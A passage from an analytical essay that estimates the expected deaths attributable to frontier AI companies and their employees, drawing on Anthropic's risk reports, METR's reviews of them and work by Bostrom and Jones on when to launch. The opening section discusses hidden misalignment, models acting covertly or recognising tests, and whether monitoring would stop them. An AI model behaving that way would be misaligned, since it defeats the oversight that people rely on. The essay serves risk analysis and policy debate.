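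*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's August report treats misalignment more formally than the other threats it covers. Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. It then considers three kinds of misalignment: bad behaviour it already knows about, hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and hidden misalignment that pervades everything a model does. It rates the expected harm from the first two as low and thinks its monitoring and other safeguards are likely to prevent them from causing a catastrophe. It considers severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has it. Anthropic also claims that its list of threats is complete enough and that there is little risk of anyone deliberately engineering a misaligned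 model.

Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would stop such a model. The chance of a severely misaligned model that the safeguards would fail to stop is then 0.8%. If one in a hundred such models went on to kill everyone, the chance of extinction would be 0.008%, or 664,000 expected deaths. These percentages are invented, but they show that a risk most people would call low can easily come close to Shlegeris's million.

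Much of Anthropic's confidence that its models have no hidden, pervasive misalignment comes from experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. The company acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe in this way was very low, but didn't think the report had shown it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of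 it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

METR had much more access when it examined the same topic in the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, for the misalignment section, METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to go on and Anthropic could veto publication. They add that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sums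 up METR's position as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

That is moderately reassuring about those models, but it would be more reassuring if the reviewers had been able to reach the same conclusion from Anthropic's evidence alone.

### What a rating of "low" covers

These ratings don't measure Anthropic's share of the total extinction risk. They apply to the models that existed on a certain date (July 15 for the August report) and to the few months until the next report. But most of the extinction risk that people like Evan Hubinger worry about comes from systems nobody has built yet. The ratings also cover catastrophes short of extinction, such as a "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

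In the worked example with a 10% total risk, the company accounts for 2 percentage points over a decade. If it published a report every six months and the risk were spread evenly, each of the 20 reports would cover a risk of about 0.1%. The company could fairly call that low every time, but the 20 reports together would cover 166 million expected deaths. The risk probably wouldn't be spread evenly, and the first reports might cover almost none of it while one late report covered nearly all.

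Anthropic's statements in November show how quickly a rating can become outdated. The company's threshold for AI-driven research is met if automation doubles the pace of progress. On November 9, it published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met this threshold. The next day, it announced in a stock-market filing that the company had met it, based on the future models it expected rather than on what it had seen from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

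### When every company takes the others as given

The five companies from the example of dividing risk by likely source, which together pose a 10% risk, can show what happens if everyone relies on marginal risk. Suppose that when a company closes, the others become more likely to be first to build the dangerous system, in proportion to their existing chances, but are no more or less careful than before. Then:

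> marginal risk = chance of being first × (company's own danger − total risk) ÷ (1 − chance of being first)

"Danger" here means the chance of catastrophe if that company is first. For company B, the result is 30% × (12% − 10%) ÷ 70%, or 0.86 percentage points.

| Company | Chance of being first | Danger if first | Source share | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points | 0 |
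| B | 30% | 12% | 3.6 points | 0.86 points |
| C | 20% | 6% | 1.2 points | −1.00 points |
| D | 10% | 10% | 1.0 points | 0 |
| E | 10% | 12% | 1.2 points | 0.22 points |
| Sum | 100% | | 10.0 points | 0.08 points |

Every company can truthfully report a marginal risk below 1 percentage point. These marginal risks add up to 0.08 percentage points, or 6.6 million expected deaths, while the industry as a whole accounts for 830 million. If all five boards read these reports and decide to go ahead, the total risk is still 10%, even though nobody has miscalculated.

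The formula compares each company with the average, so it doesn't measure a danger they all share. If the five systems were equally dangerous, every marginal risk would be zero, whether the total risk was 10% or 90%. This is another case of overdetermination, since each company's rivals would create the same risk without it.

Absolute risk doesn't have this problem. For its February report, Anthropic defined absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. By that definition, the five companies would report the figures in the "danger" column, which range from 6% to 12%, so even the safest would have to publish an alarming number. That is a good reason to require the absolute figure in every report, as Anthropic's policy does.

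Marginal reasoning also gives a different answer when a company is deciding whether to take a precaution. Suppose company A could halve the danger of its system, from 10% to 5%, without slowing down. The total risk would fall by 1.5 points, saving about 125 million lives in expectation, whatever the other four companies did. So A's marginal risk of zero doesn't justify skipping the precaution.

Anthropic's argument is about precautions that do slow a company down. Suppose C could halve its danger to 3% but would fall behind by doing so. The other four have an average danger of 11%, so every bit of ground that C loses goes to more dangerous companies. The total risk is then:

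> total risk = C's chance of being first × 3% + (1 − C's chance of being first) × 11%

If C keeps its 20% chance of being first, the total risk falls to 9.4%. If its chance drops to 12.5%, the total returns to 10% and the precaution has achieved nothing. Any further delay raises the total above 10%, and if C pauses indefinitely, it reaches 11%. A careful company can therefore have a sound reason not to take every precaution alone. But that reason is limited, because C could give up more than a third of its chance of being first before the precaution stopped being worthwhile. If all five companies halved their danger and slowed down equally, their chances of being first would not change and the total would fall to 5%.

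Anthropic's argument doesn't work for A. The other companies are on average exactly as dangerous as A, so any precaution that makes A's system safer lowers the total risk, however far A falls behind, unless A drops out of the race altogether. Only a company that is safer than its rivals can use the argument, but most companies probably think they meet that condition.

### Clauses about competitors

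Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. If it has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have them under control, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that costs no more to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay until it has done so.

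Neither promise covers the most worrying situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Company C in the example is in this position. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The first promise may not bind the company soon either, even though it has now declared that it meets the research threshold. Amodei describes its lead in the spring of 2026 as several months, and in such a close race it is hard to find clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up.

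The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause much like the footnote in Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

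OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's general reservation, but they let the least careful developer determine the minimum standard. "Meaningfully" is also a weak limit when companies judge each decision separately. If companies consider an added risk of 0.1 percentage points too small to matter, ten such decisions across the industry add one percentage point, or 83 million expected deaths. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Trust, which makes the excuse harder to use casually. But Anthropic has also given up more, because its earlier policy promised to keep absolute risk at an acceptable level, apart from the exception in the footnote.

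### Is the change an improvement?

Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by building AI carefully, Anthropic can lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He says rivals copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is claiming that Anthropic's difference made is negative, like company C's.

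Amodei admits that being ahead helps Anthropic raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field. In his reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, which is a poor trade if its own safety standards are far too low. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts up to a point. In the five-company example, C's marginal risk of −1 point assumes that its presence doesn't make its rivals more reckless. If its presence raised every other company's danger by 1.25 percentage points, closing C would leave the total at about 9.75%, so C would be slightly increasing the total risk.

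Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, counts version 3 of the policy among the signs that Anthropic is drifting from its mission, because it dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and listed sacrifices it had made anyway. For example, it had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. The example supports his claim that Anthropic will give up money for safety. It also slightly weakens the case for dropping the old commitment, since Anthropic waited for months while its rivals carried on and was still a leading developer afterwards.

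*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it won't follow. It finds that the new reports make Anthropic more transparent, although they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, the change will have made Anthropic's rivals more dangerous, and more of the risk will look "unavoidable" in Anthropic's next marginal risk analysis.

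Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk and a critic of Anthropic, objects to this whole form of argument because he thinks the public would not accept a company's low relative contribution as an excuse for putting everyone's lives in danger. He is probably right about a company like B, whose excuse would be that it adds only 0.86 points to a risk of 10%. Those 0.86 points still amount to 71 million expected deaths, and they are small only compared with the risk from its competitors. C has a better answer, because people would be in more danger without it. But they would have to take C's word for the 6%, and they never agreed to the 1.2 points of risk that come from C's own system.

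## Counting benefits, delay and future people

The expected deaths calculated so far are *gross harm*, because they count the people AI might kill but not those it might save. Many people who build AI hope that it will cure most diseases and perhaps stop ageing. *Net harm* is gross harm minus the deaths AI would prevent. Estimating it requires guessing how many deaths AI could prevent and how much sooner than ordinary medicine. It also requires guessing how much extinction risk a delay would remove, since the realistic alternative to building superhuman AI soon is usually to build it later.

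### What a year's delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive. If AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would cost 62 million lives. Each percentage point of extinction risk is worth 83 million lives, so the delay pays for itself if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 points:

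> break-even cut in risk = share of people who die each year × fraction of those deaths AI would prevent

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths, and it would break even if it reduced extinction risk by 0.075 percentage points. In Li Gan's model of racing labs, a month's delay reduces the risk by 1.3 to 2.2 points, far more than the break-even for a month, which is at most 0.06 points.

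AI can save these lives only if it doesn't cause extinction. At a total risk of 10%, the expected loss from a year's delay is therefore only 90% of 62 million lives, which lowers the break-even to 0.67 points. Counting years of life instead of lives also lowers it, because most people who die each year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, the break-even would be about 0.19 points.

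Delaying AI by a year would delay the cures it brings by a year, even if they took ten years to arrive after the AI did. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superhuman would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients around the world. But this lag makes delay less harmful only if ordinary medicine would find some of the same cures in the meantime.

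### If only living people count

In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued that extinction is much worse than 8 billion deaths because of all the people who would never live. Another user asked why this mattered, since 8 billion deaths already seemed to outweigh any medical benefit from AI. Habryka didn't think that was obvious. He said that someone who cares only about people now alive should prioritize making them immortal, and that building superhuman AI is probably the best way to do that. He posted ChatGPT's estimates of how many of the 8.23 billion people then alive would die over the coming decades.

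| By | Share who have died | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 8% | 0.65 billion |
| 2045 | 25% | 2.0 billion |
| 2055 | 49% | 4.0 billion |
| 2065 | 74% | 6.1 billion |
| 2075 | 86% | 7.1 billion |

If AI took 50 years to arrive, most of these people would die first. Habryka concluded that anyone who counts only living people should accept a 50% chance of extinction if success would extend those people's lives by more than about 35 years. He himself rejects counting only living people, and he puts the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone well above 50%.

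The first row of the table fits the current death rate, but the later rows look too high. Two billion deaths between 2045 and 2055 would be 200 million a year, more than three times the present number. The table also implies that people alive today have about 31 years left on average, whereas Bostrom assumes 40. The table therefore exaggerates the harm of a very long delay, though not of a ten-year one.

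Habryka also criticized the break-even rule, which he put at a 1% risk of extinction for each year sooner a technology arrives. A society that accepted that trade every year would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. Another user replied that the risks need not accumulate, because people won't face the same trade-off again once they have superintelligence and much longer lives.

The same user thought that even someone who counts only living people should want far more caution than the world is likely to show, and gave about a 7% chance that the world would come close to that level. To this user, it seemed sensible to wait around ten years before building wildly superhuman AI, while controlled AIs at about the level of top human experts did useful work. In Habryka's table, 8% of the people alive die during a ten-year delay, so the delay has to lower extinction risk by 8 percentage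 points to make up for those deaths. That is four-fifths of the risk for someone who starts at 10%, but less than a sixth for someone who starts at 50%. If the controlled AIs halved the number of deaths during those years, a reduction of 4 points would be enough.

A third participant asked why anyone who wants longer lives doesn't fund research on ageing directly. They estimated that the AI industry spends about $200 billion a year on research, and that longevity research gets less than $10 billion. Habryka answered that humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand, and that AI would probably do better. He may be right, but the break-even still has a weakness, because it counts every death AI would prevent in AI's favour, including those that a well-funded medical programme might have prevented without any risk of extinction.

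### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry estimates the number of future people by multiplying how long humanity might last by the average number of lives per century. He makes separate estimates for a future on Earth and for futures in which people settle the solar system, the galaxy or beyond. Even if humanity stayed on Earth, ten billion lives a century for a million years would add up to 100 trillion lives.

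If each of those lives counts as much as one today, a year's delay that leads to 62 million deaths is justified if it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.00006 percentage points, or about 1 in 1.6 million. If each counts for a thousandth as much, the threshold rises to 0.057 points, about a thirteenth of the figure for living people alone. The loss of these future lives doesn't add to expected deaths, because people who never exist can't die, so the company with 2 points of risk has 166 million expected deaths however many future people there might have been.

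Future people are hard to ignore completely. If AI kills everyone in 2035, its victims will include children born in 2030, and their deaths will be as bad as anyone else's. Including them barely changes the sum, because the world's population is growing slowly. The enormous numbers come from people who would never be born because of extinction. Those who leave these people out usually hold a *person-affecting* view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything. Others include them because they think a long and happy future is worth having, whoever lives in it.

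Matthew Barnett's objection on the Effective Altruism Forum is more practical. He thinks we have "very little reliable insight" into which actions today would improve the world millions of years from now. That is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the distant future, but it is less convincing about extinction, which would leave no human future to improve. It is harder to know whether a year's delay would lower the risk, and people who count only those alive today have to guess that too.

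Very large numbers of future lives can also outweigh every other consideration. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more, assuming at least 10 quadrillion future lives. Taken literally, this would justify a government sacrificing millions of people for a reduction in risk too small to detect. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he was extremely uneasy about politicians using it as a guide.

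### Wealth, longer lives and the risk worth taking

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

A simplified calculation with figures from his 2025 paper shows why. A typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, which American agencies value at roughly 180 years of average consumption, so each year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. Extra money is worth less to people the more they have. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, two common ways to value a year of life are:

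> slowly falling value of money: 4.5 + ln(c)
>
> quickly falling value of money: 5.5 − 1/c

Both equal 4.5 at today's consumption. The gamble is better than never building AI if the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the new life exceeds the value of the old one. This gives the following limits.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk, slow | Highest acceptable risk, quick |
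|---|---|---|
| Twice the consumption | 13% | 10% |
| Ten times the consumption | 34% | 17% |
| A hundred times the consumption | 51% | 18% |
| Twice the remaining years of life | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the consumption and twice the years | 67% | 58% |

If extra money quickly loses value as people get richer, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of no more than about 18%, because people would be risking their lives for luxuries they hardly need. Extra years of life don't lose value in this calculation, so doubling them justifies a 50% risk however quickly money loses value. The case for accepting a high risk therefore rests mainly on longer lives. Many people would refuse a 50% risk of death to double their remaining years, and for them the limits in the last two rows are too high.

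Jones's 2025 paper assumes that people will build AI and calculates how much they should spend on making it safer. His main version has a 1% risk of extinction, realised after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. If he counts only living people, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of the country's output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If he adds as many future people as there are people today, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average adult, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output.

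Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. With no weight on future people, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was very low or spending was ineffective, and at least 1% in about two-thirds. So someone who gives no weight to future generations can still favour spending a great deal on safety.

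### When to launch

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. If people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. He gets 1,400 years by assuming that AI would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. But these limits compare launching now with never launching. Even if the risk is below the limit, it may be better to wait until AI can be launched more safely.

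He therefore also calculates the best delay. Suppose the risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances, and the yearly chance of dying is m₀ before launch and m₁ afterwards. Then:

> best delay in years = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, waiting isn't worthwhile. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results, which count only living people.

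| Fall in risk each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| A tenth | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Nine-tenths | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long delay makes the most sense when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If the research achieves almost nothing, waiting is pointless, and if it achieves a lot quickly, a short wait is enough.

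Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. Most people die at the end of long lives, so far fewer would die during a short delay than his model assumes. With 0.75% in the same formula, the best delay for a 20% extinction risk that falls by a tenth each year is 11 years, up from 8 months. For a starting risk of 10%, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting nearly five years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so these delays are a little too long, but Bostrom's are much too short if the rest of his model is right.

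Valuing later years less also lengthens the delay. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's 8-month delay becomes 2.6 years. If we also assume that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, launching now is again the best choice.

In his more detailed models, the best time to pause is after a developer has a system ready but before it releases it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system. The best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had likewise found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent. It also found that selfish developers should rationally accept even higher risks, so giving them better safety techniques might not reduce the danger.

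### Crediting one company

Suppose the AI industry would end all deaths ten years earlier than other research would. This would save 620 million lives if all went well, or 558 million in expectation at a 10% total risk of extinction. Subtracting the 558 million from the 830 million expected deaths leaves a net harm of 272 million deaths. A company responsible for a fifth of both the harm and the benefit has a net harm of 54 million, or about 10,900 expected deaths for each of its 5,000 employees, compared with 33,200 before counting the benefit.

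A company has to calculate its share of the benefit by the same rule as its share of the harm. Company B in the five-company example has a 30% chance of being first to build the dangerous system and a 12% chance of causing extinction if it is. Its source share is 299 million expected deaths. Its share of the benefit is 30% × 88% × 620 million, or 164 million lives.

B might prefer to count only the difference it makes to the risk, which is 0.86 percentage points or 71 million expected deaths. It then has to count only the benefits that would be lost if it closed. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so B's closure might delay the cures by, for example, three months. In that case, B's benefit is a quarter of 62 million lives, multiplied by the 90% chance that all goes well, or about 14 million lives.

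| How B counts | Expected deaths | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Source share for both | 299 million | 164 million |
| Difference made for both | 71 million | 14 million |
| Difference made for harm, whole industry for benefit | 71 million | 558 million |

In the last row, B appears to save nearly eight people for every one it kills, but if benefits are counted the same way as harms, it kills about five for every one it saves. B's staff make this mistake when they say that rivals would create most of the danger anyway but take credit for curing cancer, which those rivals would also do. A critic makes the opposite mistake by comparing B's 299 million expected deaths with the 14 million lives saved.

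If AI arrives three months sooner, there is also less time for safety research. If that research lowers a 10% risk by a tenth each year, three months of it lowers the risk by about 0.26 percentage points. That equals 22 million lives, more than the 14 million saved by earlier cures. Company C, whose closure would raise the total risk by one percentage point, still saves lives on balance after this loss is counted. But this is mainly because C is safer than its rivals, and its medical benefits add little.

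### Benefits for some, risk for everyone

All these calculations combine gains and losses across people who stand to gain very different amounts. If AI would save a person's life, a year's delay benefits them only if it cuts extinction risk by more than roughly their own chance of dying that year. That chance is about 0.07% for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, but might be 10% for a very old person. A year's delay that removes one percentage point of extinction risk is therefore in the 20-year-old's interest but not the old person's. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way. He adds that a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor have less to lose.

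Average life expectancy can also rise in ways that hardly anyone would accept. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Bostrom has told critics that his simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not that the risk is acceptable.

The surgery comparison fails here because a surgeon normally asks the patient first. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which he concedes may be too much to ask, but he suggests that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority's consent would still expose a minority to a risk they had refused, and a large benefit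 to other people doesn't obviously make up for that. No developer has asked for either kind of consent, so for now a company can only claim that people would agree if they understood the trade-off.

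## From a company's share to one employee's

In the worked example, each of the company's 5,000 employees accounts for an average of 33,200 expected deaths if the total risk is 10%, and 3,320 if it is 1%. Someone deciding whether to take a job usually needs to know how much the risk would change if they worked somewhere else, which these averages don't measure.

The average may not describe anyone's real contribution either. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson's March 2026 column in Mint, says that a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding. If a tenth of the 5,000 employees did nine-tenths of the dangerous work, those 500 would each account for about 299,000 expected deaths, and the other 4,500 for about 3,700 each.

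The average also holds only if people stay for the whole decade that the 10% covers. If they stay two and a half years on average, 20,000 people pass through the 5,000 jobs, and the average per person falls to 8,300. The figures below are for a job held for the full ten years, so the figure for someone who stays two years is a fifth as large.

### One more employee

Doubling an AI company's staff probably doesn't double the danger it creates, because the new people have to share the same chips and many of them will work on less important things. One simple assumption is that the company's contribution to the risk grows with the square root of its staff, so that it needs four times as many people to contribute twice as much. Then:

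> added by one more employee = ½ × company's expected deaths ÷ number of employees
>
> = ½ × 166 million ÷ 5,000 = 16,600

The half comes from the square root. If the contribution grows with the number of staff raised to some other power, that power replaces the half. In a company where staff hardly matter and the power is 0.2, one more person adds 6,640. If the contribution grows in proportion to staff, the power is 1 and one more person adds the full 33,200.

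Multiplying 16,600 by 5,000 gives only 83 million, half of the company's total, because earlier employees added more. By the same formula, the first employee added 2.3 million expected deaths. A Shapley division among 5,000 interchangeable people would again give each of them the average of 33,200, twice the amount by which the company's total would fall if one of them left.

Hiring lowers a company's average expected deaths per employee, as it did at Anthropic, but it can also raise the total. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post. If OpenAI started with a one-fifth share of the risk and its contribution grew with the square root of its staff, this hiring would raise its expected deaths by a third, from 166 million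 to 221 million, while the average per employee would fall from 36,900 to 27,700.

Some evidence suggests that extra researchers add less than their proportional share, though none of it supports the square root specifically. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers what would limit progress if research labour became abundant. Most named the time needed to run experiments, which depends on computing power. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also lists computing power as a limit, one that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

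The same OpenAI post describes what happened after the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026. The computing power going to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of what was freed went to other models. Similarly, when an engineer resigns, colleagues will presumably find a use for the chips that engineer had been using.

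Company growth figures can't isolate the effect of hiring. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026 while its revenue grew by about 1,200%, according to an IBTimes UK report on the company's filing. Anthropic's models and computing power changed too, so these figures don't show that each new employee adds far more than the one before.

### Who would do the job otherwise

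When someone turns down a job, the company usually hires someone else. If that person would do 90% as much work, their work would account for 14,940 expected deaths instead of 16,600. Taking the job therefore adds 1,660 expected deaths, or 166 if the total risk is 1%.

| | Total risk 10% | Total risk 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average per employee | 33,200 | 3,320 |
| Added by one more employee | 16,600 | 1,660 |
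| Difference made by taking the job, if the next candidate would do 90% as much | 1,660 | 166 |

All of these inputs are illustrative, and the 90% has the least evidence behind it. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much worse the second choice is, and the companies may not know either. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls the replaceability argument "not that strong". Its reason is that an offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High pay and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent.

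*Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the company's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff that year. If OpenAI could hire people who would do 90% as much for half the money, keeping its current staff would make sense only if the extra tenth of their work was worth over £1 million a year per employee. But part of the cost is share awards, which are expensive partly because OpenAI has become so valuable.

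Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says companies are scared that their staff will conclude the companies are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. That fear would make little sense if everyone were easy to replace, but it concerns many people leaving at once. A company might struggle to replace three hundred engineers even if it could easily replace one.

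The figure of 1,660 also ignores what the candidate who didn't get the job does instead. If there is a 50% chance that this person joins an equally dangerous company and adds 14,940 there, the difference made by accepting the offer rises to 9,130. In that case, the main effect of accepting is that the AI industry gains a worker. Replaceability keeps the figure near 1,660 only if the other candidate does something harmless.

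Leaving a job differs slightly from never taking it, because the company needs time to find and train a successor. If that takes six months of the ten years, the job's whole contribution disappears for those months and a tenth of it disappears for the rest, which comes to about 2,400. Some posts are never refilled. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of human-level AI and only about 16 were left. In cases like that, replaceability is close to zero, but the lost work is safety work.

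Being replaceable reduces the difference an employee makes, whether their work is harmful or good. A safety test, for example, makes less difference if someone else would have written it. Whether being replaceable excuses anyone is a separate question.

### Counting days

The 16,600 assumes that the company's danger comes on top of everybody else's. If a larger company merely takes ground from equally dangerous rivals, an extra employee affects whose system kills everyone but not whether one does. Even then, the employee can still bring the danger forward. The time method estimates that effect directly:

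> expected deaths added = people alive × days brought forward × risk that each day of preparation would remove

Estimating the days requires a rough count of researchers. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher increased the field by 1/6,000. The field is much bigger now, but most of it isn't building frontier models, so 6,000 will do as a round number. Suppose dangerous systems are five years away and progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers. One more person working throughout would then bring the systems forward by half of 1/6,000 of five years, or about three hours and 40 minutes.

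If each year of preparation cuts a 10% risk by a tenth, one day cuts it by about 0.003 percentage points, or 240,000 expected deaths. Three hours and 40 minutes accounts for about 36,500. If a replacement would do 90% as much, the figure falls to 3,650, and if the total risk is also 1% instead of 10%, it falls to 365. These estimates are a little over twice the corresponding ones from the other method. The agreement is partly luck, since a field of 60,000 researchers would have made these estimates ten times smaller.

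The estimate depends even more on the value assigned to a day of delay. In Gan's model of racing labs, a month's delay prevented about 107 million expected deaths when the starting risk was 25%, or 3.5 million a day. At that rate, one researcher's three hours and 40 minutes correspond to more than 500,000 expected deaths. But delay also postpones any cures AI would bring. If AI would end all deaths on arrival, as Bostrom's break-even assumes, subtracting the people who would die while waiting reduces the 36,500 to about 13,000.

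A day of delay now may also be worth less than a day of delay later. 80,000 Hours points out that if researchers slow down while the supply of chips keeps growing, progress could be faster and more dangerous when it resumes, leaving less time to study systems just short of the dangerous ones. And a researcher at a company that is a year behind may not make the first dangerous system arrive any sooner, unless pressure from that company makes the leader speed up.

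The method's big advantage is that it requires facts an employee might know, whereas hardly anyone can say what fraction of a company's extinction risk comes from their work. For example, an engineer may well know that a fix saved two weeks of a training run, and can then ask whether the next model came out any sooner.

### What the job is

80,000 Hours thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, HR and fundraising, speed up the arrival of very powerful AI. It judges that training larger models on more data with more computing power speeds this up the most. Work done after the initial training, such as adapting a model for customers, contributes less directly, though good products attract money that pays for the next model.

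Its article dates mostly from 2024, and the distinction between the two kinds of technical work has weakened since. When OpenAI became alarmed about its agents in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage that comes after pretraining, on its latest models. People who do that work can no longer assume it adds little to the risk.

The table gives invented figures for five jobs, before any discount for replaceability. It assumes that a pretraining researcher speeds things up five times as much as a typical new employee, a product engineer or safety researcher half as much, and a security engineer a tenth as much. It also assumes that 200 safety researchers together lower the total risk by 0.2 percentage points, and that 200 security engineers prevent theft, which lowers it by 0.1 points. With square-root returns, one more safety researcher then prevents 41,500 expected deaths and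 one more security engineer 20,750.

| Job | Added by speeding up AI | Prevented | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 83,000 | 0 | 83,000 |
| Product engineer | 8,300 | 0 | 8,300 |
| Security engineer | 1,660 | 20,750 | −19,090 |
| Safety researcher | 8,300 | 41,500 | −33,200 |
| Safety researcher whose work mostly improves the product | 16,600 | 4,150 | 12,450 |

Security is the easiest of these for someone who distrusts the company to defend. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems is beneficial no matter how responsible their owner is, because a thief is unlikely to be more careful.

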